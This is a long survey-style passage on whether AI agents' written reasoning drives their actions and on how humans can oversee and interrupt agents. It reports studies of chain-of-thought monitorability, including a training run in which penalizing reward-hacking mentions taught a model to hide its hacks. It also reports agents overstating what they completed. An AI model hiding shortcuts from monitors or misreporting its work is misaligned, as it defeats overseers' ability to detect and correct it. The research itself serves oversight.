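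If software can check the result, the user doesn't have to guess how much reasoning a task needs. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest reasoning effort and raised it only after a check failed. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Part of the advantage comes from the extra attempts, since the agent at the highest setting had only one attempt. The method also needs a reliable check, which is easier to find for a math problem than for a request whose success only the user can judge.

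## Does the written reasoning determine the next action?

The written reasoning often determines the next action, at least in the small models that researchers have tested most closely. When researchers replace an agent's reasoning with reasoning that leads to a different action, the agent usually takes that action. The reasoning has less influence when the model can reach the answer without it, for example from memory.

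### Why agreement isn't enough

Thoughts and actions nearly always match. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) collected 120 trajectories, with 2,822 steps in all, from three agents that fix software bugs. They labeled by hand whether each action matched the thought before it. The action didn't match in 1.4% of steps for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover.

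A match between an agent's written thought and its next action doesn't show that the thought led to the action. Suppose an agent edits a file, writes that it should run the tests, and runs them. Running the tests was the obvious next step after the edit, so the model might have run them even without writing the thought. The log doesn't show whether the thought led to the command or the edit prompted both.

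Mismatches between reasoning and action were more common in runs that failed. They made up 3.5% of the steps in OpenHands' failed runs and 1.0% in its successful ones. At least one mismatch occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and in 1 of its 10 successful runs. Bouzenia and Pradel argue that a single mismatch can cause a failure or make a run much longer. In one run, RepairAgent set out to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one. The resulting confusion prolonged the run to step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

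The counts are weaker evidence than this case. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, so the failed runs had more chances to contain a mismatch. A hard bug could also cause both the mismatch and the failure.

### How to test for influence

To find out whether a thought matters, researchers keep the rest of the context fixed, change the thought and see whether the action changes. They do this in several ways:

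- They delete the reasoning or make the model act without writing any. This shows whether reasoning makes a difference, but it also removes the computation that goes into writing it.
- They replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots of the same length. If filler works as well, the content wasn't what mattered.
- They edit one statement, for example by changing "unlocked" to "locked", or add a sentence.
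- They transplant reasoning that the model wrote in a different situation. If the action then fits the transplanted text and not the real situation, the text had the stronger influence.

They can also cut the reasoning off partway and force the model to choose, which shows what it would have done at that point.

### The file-lock experiment

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used most of these methods on one simple task. The agent works in a file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn. It must move every unlocked log file from the logs folder to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

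The agent reads the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The harness shows the agent which file's lock changed, but not whether the file is now locked.

The agent can still work out the current state, because each toggle reverses the last one. A file that started locked is unlocked after one toggle and locked again after two. The agent can also check a file, but that uses a turn. In the episode logged below, Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning. The logs folder contained two log files, beta and gamma, and both started locked.

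| Turn | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the logs folder | Done |
| 2 | List the files | beta, gamma; the job toggles gamma |
| 3 | Check gamma | Unlocked |
| 4 | Move gamma | Moved; the job toggles beta |
| 5 | Check beta | Unlocked |
| 6 | Move beta | Moved; the job toggles beta |
| 7 | Check beta | Locked |
| 8 | Finish | – |

The agent completed the task, but it spent three of its eight turns on checks whose results followed from the announcements.

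Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file in the logs folder targeted a locked one. With reasoning before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the context. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning, compared with 44% without it, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less.

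To find out what made the difference, Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 decision points for each model and had the model choose the next command after different kinds of text. The table shows the percentage of attempts aimed at a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82.1 | 40.0 |
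| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

These rates aren't comparable with rates from full episodes, because the saved decisions leave out the first two turns. Each rate also rests on only 25 to 128 attempts. Still, the gap between the model's own reasoning and every other condition is large in both models. The dots made almost no difference, much as in Wei and colleagues' test with math problems, so the benefit depended on the content of the reasoning and not just on the extra tokens.

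The table of locks gave the most surprising result. Although the table was correct and appeared right before the command, Qwen3-8B aimed 32 of its 101 attempts at files listed as locked. Without the table, it made only 43 attempts, 21 of them at locked files, so the total number of violations was higher with the table.

Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning works out the current state and connects it to the commands that the rules allow. The full episodes suggest that the second function matters a lot. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it tried to move a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the last explicit information about the file was that it was locked, and no toggle had followed. The agent mostly failed to act on a fact that was still in its context, and had rarely lost track of a change.

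Mouseli and Moayedi then made two copies of the same history that differed only in whether one log file started locked. No later event mentioned that lock. The model wrote reasoning for each copy, and the researchers swapped the two texts. The table shows how many times Qwen3-8B moved the file in 114 such pairs.

| Reasoning before the command | File really locked | File really unlocked |
|---|---|---|
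| None | 4 | 18 |
| Written for the copy with the file locked | 0 | At most 2 |
| Written for the copy with the file unlocked | 43 | 45 |

With the reasoning held fixed, whether the file was really locked had little effect on the next action. Qwen3-8B moved a locked file 43 times when given reasoning that treated it as unlocked, although the correct state was in its context. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs.

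The result was less uniform when the history included a toggle, which required the model to update the opening value. Qwen3-8B still followed the transplanted reasoning and moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with four when it used its own reasoning. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. Its own reasoning had stopped it from moving locked files but hadn't made it move more unlocked ones, so the two texts led to similar actions.

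When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The action apparently follows the plan the reasoning arrives at, even if the facts in the text no longer support that plan. This limits what the swaps prove, because if a transplanted text ends with a decision to move a file, the model only has to carry that decision out.

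### New reasoning or old notes?

An agent can benefit from writing new reasoning before each action or from reading what it wrote at earlier steps. Mouseli and Moayedi varied these separately. They always kept the commands and their results in the context, and included or removed only the agent's own earlier text. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's attempts aimed at a locked file.

| New reasoning at each step? | Earlier text in the context | Eight turns | Sixteen turns |
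|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8 | 28.5 |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Visible replies | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Visible replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the shorter episodes, which had three toggles, writing new reasoning cut the rate by about 21 percentage points. Keeping the old reasoning too cut it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In the longer episodes, which had seven toggles, keeping the old reasoning cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also reduced repetition somewhat in the shorter episodes, where Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn when it could read its old reasoning and about 8,300 when it could not.

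When an agent acts without thinking, its earlier replies and reasoning can partly replace new reasoning. At saved decision points where Qwen3-8B acted this way, keeping this text reduced violations from 21 to 5 in 400 decisions. For Qwen3.5-9B, violations fell from 39 to 5, though partly because the agent attempted fewer moves of any kind.

An agent may act on an outdated note if the situation changes after it writes the note. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. At each point, they then announced a toggle that locked the file. When the agent acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times with its note still in the context and 10 times without the note.

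New reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, an earlier toggle had affected the same file, so the agent may have confused the new announcement with the old one. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by labeling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4". In a fresh run, the labels halved the errors, from 26 to 13, but they had no clear effect when the agent acted without reasoning.

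Other experiments give stronger evidence for keeping old reasoning. He and colleagues compared a version of DeepTool that kept its earlier thoughts with one that kept only the tool results. The version that kept its thoughts scored higher on all seven tests. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, it scored 30.0%, compared with 25.8% for the other version. The scores average eight attempts at each problem, so the gain is ten more correct attempts out of 240. The consistent gain across seven tests is more convincing than the result on any one of them, and it agrees with MiniMax's finding for M2.

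I don't think these results contradict the file-lock experiment, because the tasks differ in what the agent loses. In the file system, a short list of events contains everything the agent needs to work out the locks again at each turn. In a math problem, the tool results may be just a few numbers, while the plan and the rejected approaches exist only in the thoughts. A partial result in math also stays true, whereas a note about a lock can become false one turn later.

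Training probably matters too. DeepTool learned from trajectories with reasoning between the actions, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports the same for M2, whereas Qwen3's standard template drops old reasoning. Each model may do best with the kind of context it was trained on, but none of these studies tested that.

### When does the agent settle on an action?

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a choice forms while a model is still reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it read the whole map as text, reasoned, and moved up, down, left or right. For each decision, the researchers cut off its reasoning at up to 80 points, forced a choice at each one, and recorded the probability of each direction.

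The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning (the median was 49%). In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers could identify the sentence in which the agent announced its move. In nearly all of these, the preferred move had stopped changing before that sentence, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

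So the second half of the reasoning usually made no difference to the move. The first half was still relevant, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The written reasoning also showed the choice forming, as the agent had already named a possible move by the time its preference settled in 63% of decisions. The point where the preference settled can be identified only afterward, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, the preference still changed later in 8.9% of cases.

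Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning, combining the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When they used the first 90% of the transplanted reasoning, the model chose the move that fitted the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs. When the map and the reasoning favored the same move, the model chose it 98.5% of the time. The model usually followed the reasoning, but the map clearly had some influence too.

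The researchers could often change the agent's move by adding a single sentence, which consisted of a remark that the agent should double-check and a claim that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time if its leading move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

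Undoing the effect of bad reasoning proved much harder. When Okcu and colleagues left the mismatched reasoning in place and told the model to disregard it, the choice changed in 5.8% of cases. If that holds more generally, a person who finds a mistake in an agent's reasoning should get better results by removing the passage than by telling the agent to ignore it.

These are all choices forced at a point where the text was cut, rather than moves the agent went on to make. The added sentence also names a move, so it works much like an instruction. The experiment shows that text in the reasoning can control the choice, but not how much an ordinary sentence contributes.

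### From reasoning to decision to action

An agent can carry out its stated decision even if that decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates the step from reasoning to decision from the step from decision to action in games of Texas Hold'em poker between language models.

In the first test, the agents reasoned and then wrote their decision on a labeled line before acting. The decision and the action differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also tried a cruder method, in which a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. This method found mismatches in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of these were the program's errors, because agents mention several options as they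 reason and the program often picked one that the agent had only considered.

A high reported rate of unfaithful reasoning may therefore come from the study's method of interpreting the text. The low rates don't prove that the reasoning influences the action either, because the labeled line comes just before the action and the model can copy that line.

For the second test, Wang had the agents write out their inputs as well. Each agent estimated its equity, roughly its chance of winning the hand, and the pot odds, which are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call. It then restated a rule from its prompt: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The gap was well over 0.05, so Haiku should have raised under the rule. It decided to call, citing the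 hand's "marginal strength".

Haiku misapplied the rule in this way in 11.3% of its decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%, although it completed all the labeled lines in only 62% of its responses.

In 99.5% of its errors, Haiku called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. A model that was bad at comparing numbers would also make the opposite error, so something other than the rule, perhaps a general habit of caution, was making Haiku choose the safer option. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The rule is crude, and a good player might well call in some of these hands, but even then the written rule didn't decide the move.

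### Knowing and acting

In several of these experiments, the model had the right information but acted against it. Qwen3-8B moved files that an accurate table listed as locked. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues looked at three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model separately about that direction, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in decisions about whether to use a tool at all. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, where a calculator was available, and factual questions, where a search tool was available. Models differ in which questions they can answer without a tool, so the researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without one. If a model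 got even one of the ten answers wrong, they counted the tool as necessary for that model and question.

The models either called a tool they did not need or failed to call one they needed in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed in 39.0%.

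The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations to find where the decision went wrong. One probe predicted whether the tool was necessary, and another whether the model would call it. In most of the mismatches, the activations already correctly reflected whether the tool was needed, and the failure came between that point and the action.

However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so "knowing" may be too strong a word. The strict definition also counts a direct answer as a mismatch even if the model gets that question right nine times out of ten.

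Asking the agent what it knows isn't a reliable check. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was almost always right about whether a file was locked if no toggle had followed the last explicit statement of the file's state. When a toggle had made that statement outdated, the model tended to give the old value and did worse than guessing. Mouseli and Moayedi also copied internal activations from a run where a file was locked to a run where it was unlocked. The answer about the lock depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while the choice of command depended more on the earlier history. An agent's answer about a file can therefore conflict with its action on that file.

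### Answers that survive a contradiction

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question with written reasoning. A second model then rewrote the first reasoning step to contradict the original, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. A third model judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

| Type of question | Answer stayed the same |
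|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Science | 96% |
| Math and logic | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step was a denial that people cause global warming, but the agent still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater" and concludes that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The agent wrote all the later steps afresh, and those steps may well have determined the answer. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its usual view. Most users would want an agent to recover from a false statement in its reasoning. In the file-lock swaps, by contrast, the model received a finished text and had no chance to correct it.

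The sample is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes 500 questions but elsewhere refers to an audit of 30 reasoning traces, which is too few to produce both the 92% and the 96%. The contrast between types of question is still plausible because it fits the other experiments. A model can recall a well-known fact whatever its first step contains, but it usually has to work out a sum. The agent in the file system also had to combine events it had never seen before. Most steps in a real task depend on what the agent has just found, so they probably resemble the file system more than a quiz. But none of Khanzadeh's agents took actions in an environment, so the experiment doesn't settle this.

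### Small models and toy tasks

The strongest interventions used models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on tasks with four files or a nine-by-nine grid. Mouseli and Moayedi compared several sizes of Qwen3 and found that reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 11.5 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. Since the smaller model already made few errors with reasoning, most of that difference must come from the larger model doing better without it. A much larger model might not need to write anything down for a task this simple, so its reasoning could have little influence on its actions. The influence might return on a task hard enough to challenge the model.

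Outside researchers can't easily check whether written reasoning determines the next action in the strongest models, because they can't edit or replace reasoning that is encrypted or hidden. Bouzenia and Pradel studied agents working on real software bugs, but they only read the logs. We would learn much more from an experiment that replaces a strong programming agent's reasoning halfway through a real bug fix.

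## Can a person judge an agent's work by reading its reasoning?

People can catch some of an agent's mistakes by reading its reasoning, but they miss many others. They can catch a mistake only if the reasoning includes the relevant information and they notice it. For example, an agent may not mention that it guessed a price, or it may mention the guess in the middle of a long log that nobody reads closely.

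Both conditions are separate from whether the reasoning determines the agent's next action. For example, a thought can lead directly to a command but omit a fact that would have made the user object.

### What has to be in the text

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so on hard tasks some of the information behind an action has to pass through the text, where a person can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, calls the chance to monitor this text "new and fragile". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment that supports the argument about hard tasks. On difficult science questions, two Gemini models couldn't keep the relevant reasoning out of their text without a significant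 loss of accuracy.

The argument doesn't cover decisions that need little reasoning. Suppose a user asks a programming agent to fix a difficult bug without touching a certain folder. The agent may need pages of reasoning to find the bug, but hardly any to decide to edit a file in that folder. The trace will probably contain the diagnosis, but it may not mention the folder.

The latest measurements suggest that traces are becoming less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra's monitorability (roughly, how well an observer can detect misbehavior from what the model writes) was significantly lower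 than Sol's at most output lengths. The drop therefore isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can escape notice comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so, so it is weak evidence of how Astra behaves for ordinary users.

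Astra's design may also weaken the argument about hard tasks. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the model uses "recurrent depth", which usually means that a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Astra still writes its reasoning, unlike TAC-CoT, which replaces written thoughts with vectors. But the more a model can work out before each token, the fewer tasks require it to write down intermediate steps.

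### When training penalizes the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

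| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions, it would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end. The number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46.

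This run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run.

Penalizing a model during reinforcement learning for mentioning a trick in its reasoning can teach it to use the trick without mentioning it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem. In the first, it works honestly and fails, for a reward of 0. In the next two, it passes the tests with a trick and mentions the trick in its reasoning, so a penalty of 1 cancels its reward of 1. In the last, it uses the same trick without mentioning it and keeps the full reward. Under GRPO, the first three attempts each get an advantage of about −0.58 and the last gets +1.73. The update makes the unmentioned trick more likely, even if the model never intended to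 hide anything, and it discourages the honest attempt as much as the two that mentioned the trick.

Google therefore doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalize the shortcut itself if they detect it in the code or actions. Other kinds of pressure might also affect the trace. Yu and colleagues penalized overlong outputs, and a model could avoid that penalty by leaving out doubts as well as padding, though they didn't test this.

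### Reading a summary instead

Users of many leading models can read only a summary of the reasoning. Santano (2026) encountered this when collecting traces from four models for *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*. GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning by default and offers only a summary under other settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also returned a summary, often just simple sentences about what the model was doing at each step. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned its reasoning at length, although some of it was gibberish.

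A summary of a reasoning trace is one step further than the trace from whatever produced the action. The trace may already omit something important, and the summary omits more. Doubts and small assumptions are easy to drop because they don't change the outline of what happened. A summary of DeepSeek's weather log, for example, could drop the model's remark that the two forecasts matched. If a summary mentions no doubts, the reader can't tell whether the model had none or the summary left them out.

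### What people miss in a full trace

Even a detailed trace doesn't help if people overlook the important line. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that lets a person follow and correct an agent as it browses the web. The system's trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

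In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could change the plan or try again, so the results measure the person and the agent together.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

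The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

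In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several read it only if something in the final result looked wrong. Checking this way can catch an absurd answer but can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks much like a real one.

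### Three shorter versions

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification had a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member wouldn't bring guests.

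Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could open the full trace. They could also say they had insufficient information, which counted as the right response for some tasks.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

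The specification did best but took longest, partly because participants went back to the full trace more often. The evidence for this ranking is weak because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of just 23 judgments. Each type of summary also came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

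When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one.

The same plan can produce a right answer or a wrong one. In the aquarium example, a sensible person would open the website, find the prices, multiply them by the number of visits and compare the totals. The agent did the same, except that it guessed one of the prices. A reader who compares the agent's plan with their own is checking the part most likely to be right. A flowchart encourages this comparison because it shows the plan but leaves out most of the details of how the agent carried it out.

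Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of", but an answer could still fail a criterion the person hasn't thought of. Others checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

Few people check all of an agent's work. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people verify an answer only if the effort is low enough. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they supervise agents by spot-checking and rough judgment rather than full review. If one of an agent's 40 steps is wrong and a person checks five at random, they have a one in eight chance of checking the faulty one.

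Hiding the process isn't a good solution, though, because participants also used it to find real errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, as the task required. Some also found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the steps that had produced them.

### Requirements and evidence beside the steps

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification next to the full trace. Marks showed whether the agent had met, contradicted or failed to settle each requirement. Requirements and assumptions linked to the relevant lines of the trace and to highlighted parts of the screenshots.

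Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

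Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a slight correction for small samples. The new interface saved 41 seconds, and individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers, two with the standard trace and none with the new one.

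With so few participants, the other effects are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could range from negligible to very large. Still, greater confidence in wrong answers is a worrying result for a tool meant to help people find them.

The check marks may help explain it. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent falsely claimed in its trace to have met it. The interface made the agent's claims easier to find but did not test whether they were true.

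Conditions for judging answers were also better in the study than in ordinary use. Participants knew their job was to judge the answer, and they had about five minutes and a web browser. Many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

Better displays can make reasoning easier to follow without making judgments more accurate. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of interactive diagrams of reasoning, one participant said the diagrams showed how the steps connected, which plain text did not. But participants in the Magentic-UI study also felt surer when they were wrong, so a sense of understanding is not enough to show that a display works.

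Participants in all three studies cared about where the agent's information came from, and some wanted to know which sources it had never opened. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." A list of the agent's assumptions helps because each one points to an alternative the agent didn't try.

### A second model as reader

A second model can read every line of a trace without the lapses in concentration a person might have. Santano used Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether a model's answer followed from its reasoning. This is a weaker test than checking whether the reasoning produced the answer, but it needs only the text, not an experiment. The checker looks for problems such as an answer that contradicts the reasoning's conclusion or ignores a concern raised in the reasoning.

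On 60 test transcripts, many edited to contain such a mismatch, the checker found 71% of the mismatches, and 96% of its flags were right. It didn't correctly label any of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was much worse at recognizing subtle problems.

Santano then ran the checker on transcripts from existing safety tests. Mismatch rates ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training. But the checker had only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and the full reasoning may have contained the link to the answer that the summaries lacked.

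A consistent trace can also be wrong. If an agent guesses a ticket price and calculates correctly from there, its answer follows from its reasoning but may still be incorrect. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether evidence supports each step before the agent acts. A second language model, the auditor, looks for faults such as missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified conclusions. The system repairs only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more faults. In the aquarium task, such an auditor could flag the guessed price because no web page supported it.

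Yuan and colleagues report that the method made the reasoning better supported. Its effect on the answers was modest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, it gave exactly the right answer 43.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought and 43.1% for a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer.

A second model that reads only the reasoning can't find what the reasoning leaves out, so OpenAI's internal monitoring covers full trajectories, including actions and their results. The participant with the pizza order could likewise have found the mistake by looking in the cart.

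## How can a person step into a running task, and does the agent adapt?

People can step into a running task at almost any point, from editing the plan before the first action to undoing the work afterward, but it is much less certain that the agent will adapt. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a set of web tasks in which the user added a requirement partway through. The best model completed 55% of the tasks, and the others completed between 22% and 44%.

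In the first Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that participants often changed their minds about what a correct result was while the agent worked. Eight of the 12 also wanted to do something else while the agent ran, so they could easily be away when it needed correcting.

The table lists the main ways to step in, roughly in the order in which they come up during a task.

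| Intervention | What the harness does | What enters the context | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Waits before the first step | The edited plan | Usually nothing |
| Approving an action | Holds one tool call until the person decides | The call's result, or a refusal | All earlier actions |
| Sending a message | Adds the message to its next request | The message, after the latest observation | All earlier actions, and often the one in progress |
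| Editing a thought | Replaces the text and has the model continue from there | The new thought instead of the old one | Every action since the old thought |
| Taking over | Gives the person control of the browser or terminal | The state the person leaves behind | The agent's actions and the person's own |
| Stopping | Cancels the model's output or the running tool | Nothing, unless the run resumes | Everything up to the stop, including part of an unfinished command |
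| Undoing | Restores saved files or an earlier state | Ideally, a note of what it restored | Anything the saved state doesn't cover |

### Before an action runs

Magentic-UI shows its plan before it starts, and the user can edit it. If the task is to buy museum tickets, for example, the user can tell the agent to prefer the museums' own websites to resellers. At this stage there is no work to redo, but the user has to anticipate the problem. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the youth price only after it had failed to find it, so the guess couldn't have appeared in the plan.

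*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a review page for agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code. In one example, Claude Code had to train a small image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked which of two software frameworks to use and showed none of the later steps. On the review page, each step was a card that the user could edit, move or delete. The user added requirements to save a copy of the model every ten passes through the data and to keep the graphics chip more than 90% busy. Claude Code then carried out the edited plan.

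Magentic-UI requires the user's approval before any irreversible action, such as a payment. At that point the model has written the tool call, but the harness hasn't run it. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal in place of a result and has to try another approach.

AgentClick also lets the user change what the agent is about to do. When Claude Code drafted a stiffly formal email, the user asked for a lighter paragraph with emoji, then approved the new version. The system saved the reason for the change in a memory file, and the agent wrote the next draft in the lighter style without a reminder.

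Such edits have to reach the model as well as the recipient. If the user rewrote a paragraph and the harness sent it without passing the change to the model, the model would continue as if its own draft had gone out. AgentClick returns the edits to the agent along with the approval.

However, AgentClick's approval step relies on the agent to follow written instructions about when to submit a proposal and wait. Developers can therefore add it to an existing agent without changing the code, but an agent that misjudges which steps are important could act without asking. By contrast, a rule in the harness applies to every call, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated their system in three walkthroughs and ran no user study, so they have no data on how often an agent skips the review.

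### Sending a message during the run

A model can't take in new text while it is writing. It reads a message only when the harness sends the next request, so the harness must either wait for the current step to finish or cancel it. If it waits, the next context is

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, u)

where u is the user's message. By then the harness has carried out the action aₜ. If the message is "don't email the client yet" and aₜ was the email, it comes too late.

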